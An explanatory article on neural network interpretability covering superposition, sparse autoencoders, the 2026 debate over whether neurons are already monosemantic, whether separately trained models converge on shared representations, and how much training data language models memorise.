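In a real layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016 (1/√4,096), so they are nearly perpendicular. A layer that size can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at once.

The toy calculation shows when superposition is beneficial, but it doesn't show that trained networks use it. Its features are also independent, unlike real features such as "cat" and "whiskers", so a network short of space has no similar features to group together.

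*Complete or Sparse* (2026) treats concept encoding as a problem of finding the optimal code. It assumes that a few of the hidden variables generate each input and that activations cannot be negative. In the statistically optimal code, single neurons match single variables if there are enough neurons. Otherwise, the variables are each spread over many neurons, but they can still be recovered by compressed sensing, a family of methods that reconstruct a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. On this theory, clean neurons and superposition can both be optimal, and the number of neurons determines which one appears.

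A polysemantic neuron is not in itself evidence of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other causes of polysemanticity, including perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, as in the rotated toy classifier, and features that the network encodes nonlinearly.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does store features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing them in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that trains on the activations of the first while the first network's weights stay fixed. For each activation vector h, it computes

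z = max(0, E h + c)

ĥ = D z + b

and its training reduces

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The vector z typically has many more entries than h. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z gives its strength. The loss penalises poor reconstruction and also penalises activity in z, with λ setting the balance, so training favours explanations that use few directions. Engineers commonly fix each column of D at length 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making z tiny and the columns long. After training, researchers look at the inputs that most activate each entry and try to name it. (A related tool, the transcoder, learns to reproduce what an MLP computes rather than the activations at one point.)

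The equation for ĥ has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, so a sparse autoencoder assumes the hypothesis rather than testing it. It would return a list of directions even if the network encoded some concepts in another way.

The sparsity penalty also distorts the result. Suppose a single feature is active with strength 1 and the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. The loss for an estimated strength z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the autoencoder estimates a strength of 0.95. More seriously, the penalty can merge features. In the triangle, the first and second features together produce (0.5, 0.87). Reconstructing this vector from the three true directions takes two active entries and incurs a penalty of 2λ, but adding a fourth entry for the pair reduces the penalty to λ. If the pair is common enough, training can create this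 combined entry even though the network stores the features separately.

Even so, people generally find sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than neurons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the features were significantly more monosemantic (closer to representing one concept each) than the original neurons, which suggested that researchers had been using the wrong coordinate system by studying individual neurons.

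Sparse autoencoders can score well on common aggregate quality measures even when they are trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. One possible reason is that text already contains sparse features, and random layers largely preserve them. For example, a random network gives every occurrence of "boar" the same starting vector, so an autoencoder could find a "boar" entry without any learned computation. Some entries in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but we can't tell which from an average score. A high score is much stronger evidence of learned computation when the same method scores poorly on a random network.

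### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups questioned whether researchers needed to replace neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied circuits, the sets of connected units that carry out particular tasks, such as subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "the cats"). They found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes these neuron circuits as comparable to the autoencoder ones in sparsity and in faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. A small circuit is easier to study than a large one, but its neurons may not each have a meaning people can name.

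In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons have one main job and that the field had misread its standard evidence for superposition. He had helped produce some of that evidence, and he works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's most famous example is the cat-and-car neuron. An earlier explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, considered whether such a neuron might detect a shared property, such as sleekness. A sleekness detector should also fire on snakes and ferrets, but the explainer reported that experiments had found only cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the shared property is a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.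 Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

Once we know which objects activate a neuron, it is easy to find something they have in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that fires for sports cars, kiwifruit, shotguns and ceramic tiles, and then reveals that Italy makes or grows all of them. A real network might learn that grouping, but a determined reader could find a link between almost any four objects. The V-shape account is stronger because it predicts responses to new images, but the evidence for it is a handful of examples, such as pool tables and snail shells, rather than a measured error rate.

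Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In an example quoted by the blogger thezvi, another neuron seemed to fire on the letters "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr" in them. In superposition, by contrast, a network puts unrelated features together because they rarely occur at the same time.

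Cammarata compared these explanations by retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. After he updated the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smaller versions should have more neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. He reports that their neurons instead responded to broader concepts, such as many kinds of car. This is good evidence that poor architecture made many of InceptionV1's neurons hard to interpret. It is weaker evidence about language models, which probably have to distinguish many more things than a photo classifier.

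### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

The essay attracted attention partly for its numbers.

| Year | Model | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | 307,200 neurons | about 1.7% interpretable by the most generous measure |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | random sample of 500 neurons | about 70% with one main meaning |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles, in preliminary audits | roughly 90% with one main job, about 7% with two related jobs, about 2–4% not yet understood |

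In the 2023 project, which Cammarata started while at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, such as "fires on military words", and the researchers measured how well it matched the neuron's real activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that explanations reached a correlation of at least 0.8 for more than 1,000 neurons. A neuron could fail this test because it had many jobs or because GPT-4 described a single job badly. The 2026 figures come from a judgement of how many jobs a neuron has, which depends on how the auditor groups its activations. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

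The comparison also changes the model and the unit. Modern language models often use neurons whose activation is the product of two parts:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the MLP's input, and g and u are two vectors of weights. SiLU is a smooth function similar to max(0, z), so it acts as a gate that is nearly closed when g · x is very negative. When the gate is open, the activation has the same sign as u · x. The neuron therefore has a positive pole, where it adds its output vector, and a negative pole, where it subtracts it. If one pole fires for wild boars and the other for lipstick, an audit that treats each pole as a unit would find two units with one concept each, rather than one neuron that mixes both.

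The two GPT-2 XL figures at least come from the same model. If the judgements are sound, a random sample of 500 puts the 70% within about 4 percentage points of the true rate. But the tools and the definition of success both changed, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the increase comes from better tools rather than a looser standard.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons that respond to one thing depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one thing. His "Titanic" neuron also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. When he considers only strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are small.

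### Objections and further tests

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly over words, since the 90% figure is much easier to reach if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one meaning rather than two. The definition matters in practice, though, because someone told that a neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself".

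Hindustan Times reports that Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that looks harmless could contribute to something harmful in combination with others. Head Topics reports a related objection, that a full account has to explain how neurons connect into circuits as well as what each one does.

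Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), also from Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The model therefore depends little on most weak activations, which supports Cammarata's focus on strong ones.

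They then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning the earlier units that made it fire and the later units that used its output. Most neurons had only one group, or one that accounted for overwhelmingly more of the effect than the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions by giving them to a judge model, which distinguished passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. In ordinary use, if a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 100 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, about five out of six of its positive predictions will be wrong. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the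 recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

Another test is to look at what a neuron adds to the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

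Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A concept can therefore be distributed over many neurons even when each has a fairly clear meaning.

*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) measured how strongly the neurons in a middle layer of Qwen3.8-27B responded to archetypes (recurring patterns such as a tipping point), topics and languages. Few neurons specialised in one of the three, and most contributed to many archetypes, topics and languages. This does not refute Cammarata outright, because a neuron with one narrow job, such as detecting tipping points in English texts about climate, would also score as a mixture of archetype, topic and language. It does show that how specialised a neuron appears depends on the categories an auditor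 uses.

How a network encodes a concept may also change with the text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one original purpose of interpretability research was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

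Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the residual stream still has to hold overlapping directions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another. The essay's evidence is mainly about whether MLP neurons mix unrelated concepts. Methods such as sparse autoencoders could remain useful in the residual stream either way.

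### Curved geometry

Some concepts fit poorly into the linear formula. The days of the week form a cycle, and experiments from 2024 found that several language models represent them roughly in order around a circle. If the days were evenly spaced, neighbouring days would be about 51.4 degrees apart, and moving two days ahead would be a rotation of about 102.9 degrees from any starting day.

On such a circle, features no longer combine by addition. The sum of the vectors for Monday and Wednesday points at Tuesday, which makes sense as the day in between, although the same kind of result was an error in the pentagon of five unrelated features. Doubling the length of Tuesday's vector doesn't mean "more Tuesday" either, as the formula would require. The circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to find it, but neither alone represents the day of the week.

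Numbers can have a similar layout. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery* mentions arithmetic neurons that group by Fourier features, which are waves that repeat at fixed periods. A pair of waves with period 10 places the number n at an angle of 36n degrees on a circle, so 7, 17 and 27 share a point and the position gives the last digit. Waves with other periods can separate those numbers.

A sparse autoencoder can describe a curve only by covering it with many directions. The days of the week might get seven entries in its dictionary, with nothing to show that they form a cycle. For a continuous property such as an object's angle, the number of entries would depend on the size of the dictionary rather than on the property.

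Image models may also need more than one dimension to represent an object. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes on an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes a rabbit feature that occupies a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. Goodfire also published an animation in which the activations for a walking wolf move in step with the animal. This suggests, according to the notes, that the model tracks the animal, its parts and its position together in one small subspace. The animation isn't conclusive evidence, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in interpretability methods. Balsam doesn't expect one tool to work everywhere. He favours methods that look for whole subspaces in the residual stream, and considers MLPs already fairly sparse and tractable.

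## Do separately trained models learn the same representation?

A representation could reflect the world, the training set or chance features of one training run, such as the random starting weights. Comparing separately trained models helps to distinguish these. If two networks differ only in their starting weights but arrange the same photos differently, the arrangement depends partly on those weights. If networks trained on different photos, or on text, arrange things the same way, no single dataset can explain the similarity, though something the datasets share still could.

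### Why raw coordinates cannot be compared

Maiorca imagines two equally accurate image networks. One represents a Persian cat with 512 numbers that start 0.82, −0.34, 0.91, and the other with 2,048 numbers that start −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. The first number in one list doesn't correspond to the first number in the other.

Lists of equal length are no easier to compare. Rotating the toy classifier's last hidden layer by 45 degrees changed the coordinates but not the scores. Two training runs could produce the original and the rotated version, and their coordinates would differ even though the models behave the same.

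A rotation preserves the relations between inputs. For example, the dot product of the clear cat photo and the ambiguous photo is 1.15 in both versions. Researchers can therefore compare how two networks relate the same inputs to one another.

### Similarity scores

The best-known score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Researchers pass the same n inputs through both networks and subtract each network's average representation. For each network, they then fill an n-by-n table with the dot products between inputs. If K and L are the two tables,

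CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²) × √(Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²))

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each read as one long vector, and runs from 0 to 1. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves CKA unchanged, but other linear changes can alter it. For example, stretching one axis can lower the score, even though the next layer could easily undo the stretch.

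Two networks can also have a high CKA despite an important difference between them. Suppose the toy classifier places one photo each of a cat, a dog and a car at their class vectors, while a second network places both the cat and the dog at (1, 0) and the car at (−2, 0). The CKA between the two networks is 0.71, although the second cannot tell the cat from the dog.

To compute mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, researchers list the k other inputs closest to each input in each network. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, so it ignores exact distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that, for n inputs, two unrelated representations have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1). Neither score measures whether a network uses the information it encodes.

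### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers join the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B and train only a small connecting layer between them. If the combined network performs well, A's representation contains the information B's later layers need, in a form that the connecting layer can convert. For the toy classifier and its rotated copy, that layer only has to learn a 45-degree rotation. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses connecting layers of very low capacity so that they align the representations without improving the model.

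Stitching can succeed even when two models' representations differ. If A encodes breed and B only sorts photos into cat, dog and car, the connecting layer can discard breed without affecting the result. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that a stitch between small image networks could reach high accuracy even when it fed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the connecting layer finds a representation that differs from the one the receiving layer normally gets but leads to similar answers.

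Maiorca also describes a way to stitch networks without training a connecting layer. It replaces each representation with its cosine similarities to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. If the anchors are three photos whose representations lie at the toy class vectors, the clear cat photo becomes (0.95, −0.20, −0.75) in both the original and the rotated network. The method requires knowing which anchors correspond in the two networks.

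### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, with different objectives and on different kinds of input. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where the shadows on the wall correspond to the training data.

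Some of the evidence comes from earlier stitching experiments. Researchers aligned a network trained on ImageNet with one trained on a dataset of places, and the combined network still performed well. Others connected an image network to a language model with a single linear map, and the combination could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models using nearest-neighbour overlap. Models that did well on a wide range of new tasks agreed with one another more than weak models did. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and their captions, giving the vision models only the images and the language models only the captions. They tested whether images that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. Better language models generally agreed more with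 better vision models.

The overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. With ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs, chance would give about 0.01 for one pair of layers, and somewhat more for the best of many layer pairs. The models therefore agree more than chance would predict, but far from completely. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

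"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained models converge on similar representations. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should stop large networks from using their extra capacity to fit the same data in unusual ways.

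They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Certain contrastive learners, trained to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs, reach

f(a) · f(b) = ln [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c

where f(a) is the embedding of observation a, P(a) is how often a occurs, P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b, and c is a constant. If cats appear in 2% of all scenes but 10% of scenes near a litter tray, the logarithm is ln 5, or about 1.61. Now suppose every event has exactly one photo and one caption, and no two events share either. Photos then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so an image learner and a text learner end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant.

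Real captions leave out most of what a photo shows, and a photo can't easily convey a statement like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that this limits convergence. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions gave higher agreement with vision models, as one would expect from their account.

It is also unclear what the models are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to one. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. It argues that similar internal structure alone does not establish what a representation is about.

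### Translation without paired examples

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator called vec2vec to convert one text model's embeddings into another's, without using embeddings of the same text from both models.

The translator maps embeddings from both models into a shared space and back out. It is trained to preserve the dot products between texts' embeddings and to produce translations that a second network cannot tell from real embeddings. It is also trained to recover the original embedding after translating it to the other model's space and back, or after passing it through the shared space and back to its own model. For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues used two separate sets of a million passages, both from a dataset of questions and Wikipedia answers.

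A translation counted as correct if the nearest real embedding in the target model belonged to the right text. This test is too easy for models built on the same pretrained network, because untranslated embeddings already match the right text at least 99% of the time. The table gives the ranges for models built on different networks.

| Test data | Average cosine similarity to the correct embedding | Right text nearest | Number of candidates |
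|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.74–0.87 | 82–100% | 8,192 |
| Tweets | 0.67–0.85 | 53–100% | 800 |
| Medical records | 0.66–0.85 | 1–60% | 8,192 |
| Questions and answers, to or from CLIP | 0.62–0.78 | 0–72% | 8,192 |

The first row is strong evidence that these text models share a geometry, since untranslated embeddings almost never found the right text. The cosine similarities are much less informative, because they are about as high for medical records as for tweets, even though the translator often fails to identify the right record. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because training was unstable and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

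Shared geometry also creates a security risk. Someone who steals a database of embeddings can translate them into the space of a model they know and recover some of the content. For some pairs of models, this revealed information about up to 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, as judged by an AI model.

### Do larger models really agree more?

Gröger and colleagues found that width and depth can each make larger models look more alike when they aren't. For two tables of independent random numbers, each with n inputs and d dimensions, CKA is about d/(n + d), so it rises with width. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.8 even though the representations have nothing in common. (Real activations vary along fewer directions, so their chance level is usually lower.) Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report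 the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could score high by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the comparison many times. They took a high score from the shuffled comparisons, subtracted it from the real score, and rescaled the result so that perfect agreement stayed at 1. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

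*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in more than scale. CKA compares distances across the whole sample, while neighbour overlap compares only which points are closest. Comparing their results therefore can't show whether agreement is limited to short distances or to the order of distances.

The correction may also remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, traced part of the lost trend to the correction's use of the highest score over all layers. The layers with the highest chance score may not be those with the highest real score, so the correction can subtract more than chance contributed. For one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language model, corrected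 CKA still rose with size. Whether models converge in overall geometry is therefore an open question.

Neighbour overlap depends on the sample size. Shi and colleagues discuss another 2026 study, in which Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapsed on larger evaluation sets and concluded that models share only coarse structure. But ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 photos and the closest 0.001% of a million, so a match in the larger set depends on much finer distinctions. The overlap stays much steadier if the number of neighbours grows with the sample. Both studies are consistent with models that separate cats from cars in similar ways but differ in which two tabby cats they place closest together.

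### Shared data and shared design

Language models may learn similar representations because they train on much the same web text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models. Words on related topics formed robust clusters in three models, but true synonyms did so in only one. This suggests that the models mostly learned which words occur together in their training text, although the study leaves the question open.

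That result doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, whose idealised learners also model which things occur together. The disagreement is about whether these patterns come from the world or from what people choose to write about and photograph. Researchers could test this by training models on datasets that describe the same things but mention them together at different rates.

Models can have similar representations without any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports higher CKA similarity between language models with random weights (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Untrained transformers share a design and receive the same text, and random layers can preserve the structure in that text. A high score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing. Shared design is a less convincing explanation for agreement between vision and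 language models, because they receive different inputs.

### Same picture, different internals

Two networks can give the same output for every input but compute it differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies this in networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel shows the network's full output, and researchers can also display each hidden neuron's activations as a picture.

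One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones that interested them from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm made the next set by changing the weights of the chosen pictures' networks and occasionally adding neurons. One line of descent led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

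The hidden neurons in the two networks look very different. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could adjust the mouth or make the skull wink, while changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

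Kumar and colleagues call the second kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in separate pieces, such as the two sides of the skull, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations.

A simple rotation of the features, so that they don't line up with single neurons, probably doesn't explain the disorder in the trained network. The disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the network's activations along other directions and when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

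Gradient descent may not be the main cause either. The evolved network started small, and its ancestors' images were symmetrical, then face-like, before any looked like a skull. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to match a fixed picture without human choices to guide it. This suggests that aiming directly at a fixed target matters more than the training algorithm.

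The skull network is weak evidence about large models. Its training data included every pixel, so it never had to predict an unseen one, and drawing both sides with the same neurons would have had little benefit. A language model is trained on the same pattern in many contexts and has to handle new ones, so reusing neurons should be more useful. Kumar and colleagues describe the picture networks as a toy domain.

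Their evidence from language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but it could be using one counting procedure or several that all work. More direct studies of models' internals found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, some specific to a few squares.

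Fractured representations could coexist with the convergence that Huh and colleagues measured. CKA and neighbour overlap compare where a layer places inputs, and two networks could place inputs similarly even if they compute the positions differently. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually learns symmetry as a single rule or just gets better at drawing each skull.

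## How much of its training data does a model keep?

A model could retain parts of its training set in its weights and details of the input it is processing in its activations. These two kinds of retention are largely separate. For example, a language model summarising an email may hold every word of it in its activations even if its weights contain no trace of it.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues gave the photos in CIFAR-10 random labels, so that a photo of a frog might have the label "truck". They trained standard image networks on them without changing any training settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on test photos.

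This result rules out a popular explanation of why networks work on unseen data, which is that they can represent only simple rules. A model with that limit is unlikely to fit a large training set by accident, so a rule that fits should also hold for new examples. But as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, such a model would have failed to fit labels that follow no rule. Networks that do well on real photos can also memorise, so their success must have some other cause. Regularisation (methods such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions) isn't enough to explain it, because Zhang and colleagues found that networks could generalise well without it.

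The experiment shows that a network can memorise random labels, but not that it does so when the labels are correct. A label picked at random from ten options contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits, so the labels of all 50,000 training photos contain about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. The network has to tell the photos apart to give each its assigned label, but it doesn't have to store enough to redraw them. It also learns something about the photos themselves, which can help in later training on real labels, according to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020).

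### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Getting a language model to output a text doesn't prove that the model memorised it. A model that can do arithmetic may give the right answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" without having seen the question. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) deals with this problem by treating memorisation as compression.

If a model gives a text the probability p, a standard compression method can use the model to store the text in about −log₂ p bits. Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model, which represents what general patterns reveal about the text:

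memorised bits = log₂ [ max(p(x), p_ref(x)) / p_ref(x) ]

For example, if the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁷⁰, the passage takes 70 bits to encode instead of 100, and the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. If the trained model predicts the passage no better than the reference model does, it has memorised none of it. Morris and colleagues call the number of bits saved unintended memorisation, and count the rest of the information the model holds about the data as generalisation.

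The result depends on the reference model. For real text, Morris and colleagues mostly used a larger model trained on much more data. If the reference model lacked a general skill that the trained model had, the formula would count that skill as memorisation.

### Bits per parameter

To find out how much a model can hold, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on data with no patterns to generalise from. Every sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

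As the dataset grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters (weights and biases) reached about 25.1 million bits, enough to store roughly 35,700 sequences. Across models of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data.

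For a model with one billion parameters, this gives

3.6 × 1,000,000,000 = 3.6 billion bits = 450 megabytes

The weights of a model with 1 billion parameters take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. According to Morris and colleagues, current language models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter. At 100 tokens per parameter, this model would train on 100 billion tokens. If it spread its capacity evenly over them, it would keep 0.036 bits per token, far too little to reproduce the text.

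But nothing forces the model to spread its capacity evenly. If a reference model needs 3 bits per token for ordinary text, 450 megabytes could hold 1.2 billion tokens exactly. That is only about 1% of the dataset, but it amounts to thousands of books. (This is an upper limit, since it leaves no room for anything else.)

Other experiments give lower estimates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels, and Morris and colleagues cite an earlier study of how many facts a model can store.

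| Estimate | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Capacity at one billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.6 | 450 MB |
| The earlier study they cite | Facts | about 2 | 250 MB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 98 MB |

These figures describe what particular training runs achieved, so better training might let a model store more. Morris and colleagues' random-sequence experiments also stopped at about 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a billion-parameter model is a large extrapolation. Such a model can probably store hundreds of megabytes, but capacity is not fixed at 3.6 bits per parameter.

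### When the dataset exceeds capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with deduplicated web text. Models trained on very small datasets memorised them completely and could finish every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the datasets grew, total memorisation rose until the model reached its capacity, then fell as general patterns replaced details of individual passages.

Performance on unseen text changed at about the same point. It got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest this happens because a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages have in common. The timing supports this explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish that lack of room causes the change. A model can also generalise while it still has room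 to memorise, as the random-label networks do when trained on real labels.

On the largest datasets, models correctly completed passages from their training data about as often as passages they had never seen, so the training passages they still completed were predictable rather than memorised.

A model can also retain traces of a passage that it can't reproduce. A membership inference test uses a model's loss on a passage to guess whether the passage was in the training set. The test scored 0.97 on some of Morris and colleagues' models, where 0.5 is chance, even though none of those models' training passages could be extracted. The score falls as the dataset grows. A formula fitted to smaller models predicted 0.55 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 171 million training examples, and the measured score was 0.546. By the same formula, the test should be useless on most current language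 models. That prediction is for an average passage and this simple test, so a passage the model memorised unusually well could still be detected.

### Repeated and rare examples

Repetition makes a passage more useful for a model to store. If a passage appears 1,000 times in the training set, using 200 bits of capacity to store it lowers the total loss 1,000 times as much as storing a passage that appears once. Each copy also produces another gradient step in much the same direction. Morris and colleagues cite earlier research which found that duplicates account for much of the memorisation.

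Rare examples are harder to predict from general patterns. A model soon learns to predict an ordinary sentence fairly well, so the sentence then produces only a small gradient. An unusual text keeps producing large gradients until the weights encode something specific to it. Training on other examples probably also overwrites less of this information, because they rarely contain the same tokens.

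Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters past its capacity on mostly English text without duplicates. The model generally memorised the passages with the rarest words most. Of the twenty passages it memorised most, 17 contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. It could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

The average of 0.036 bits per token is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized a particular text. Researchers have recovered verbatim training text from language models, including commercial ones, and training images from image generators.

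### Recovering a prompt from hidden states

The activations retain far more about the current input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give a standard transformer the same final hidden state, the vector it uses to predict the next token.

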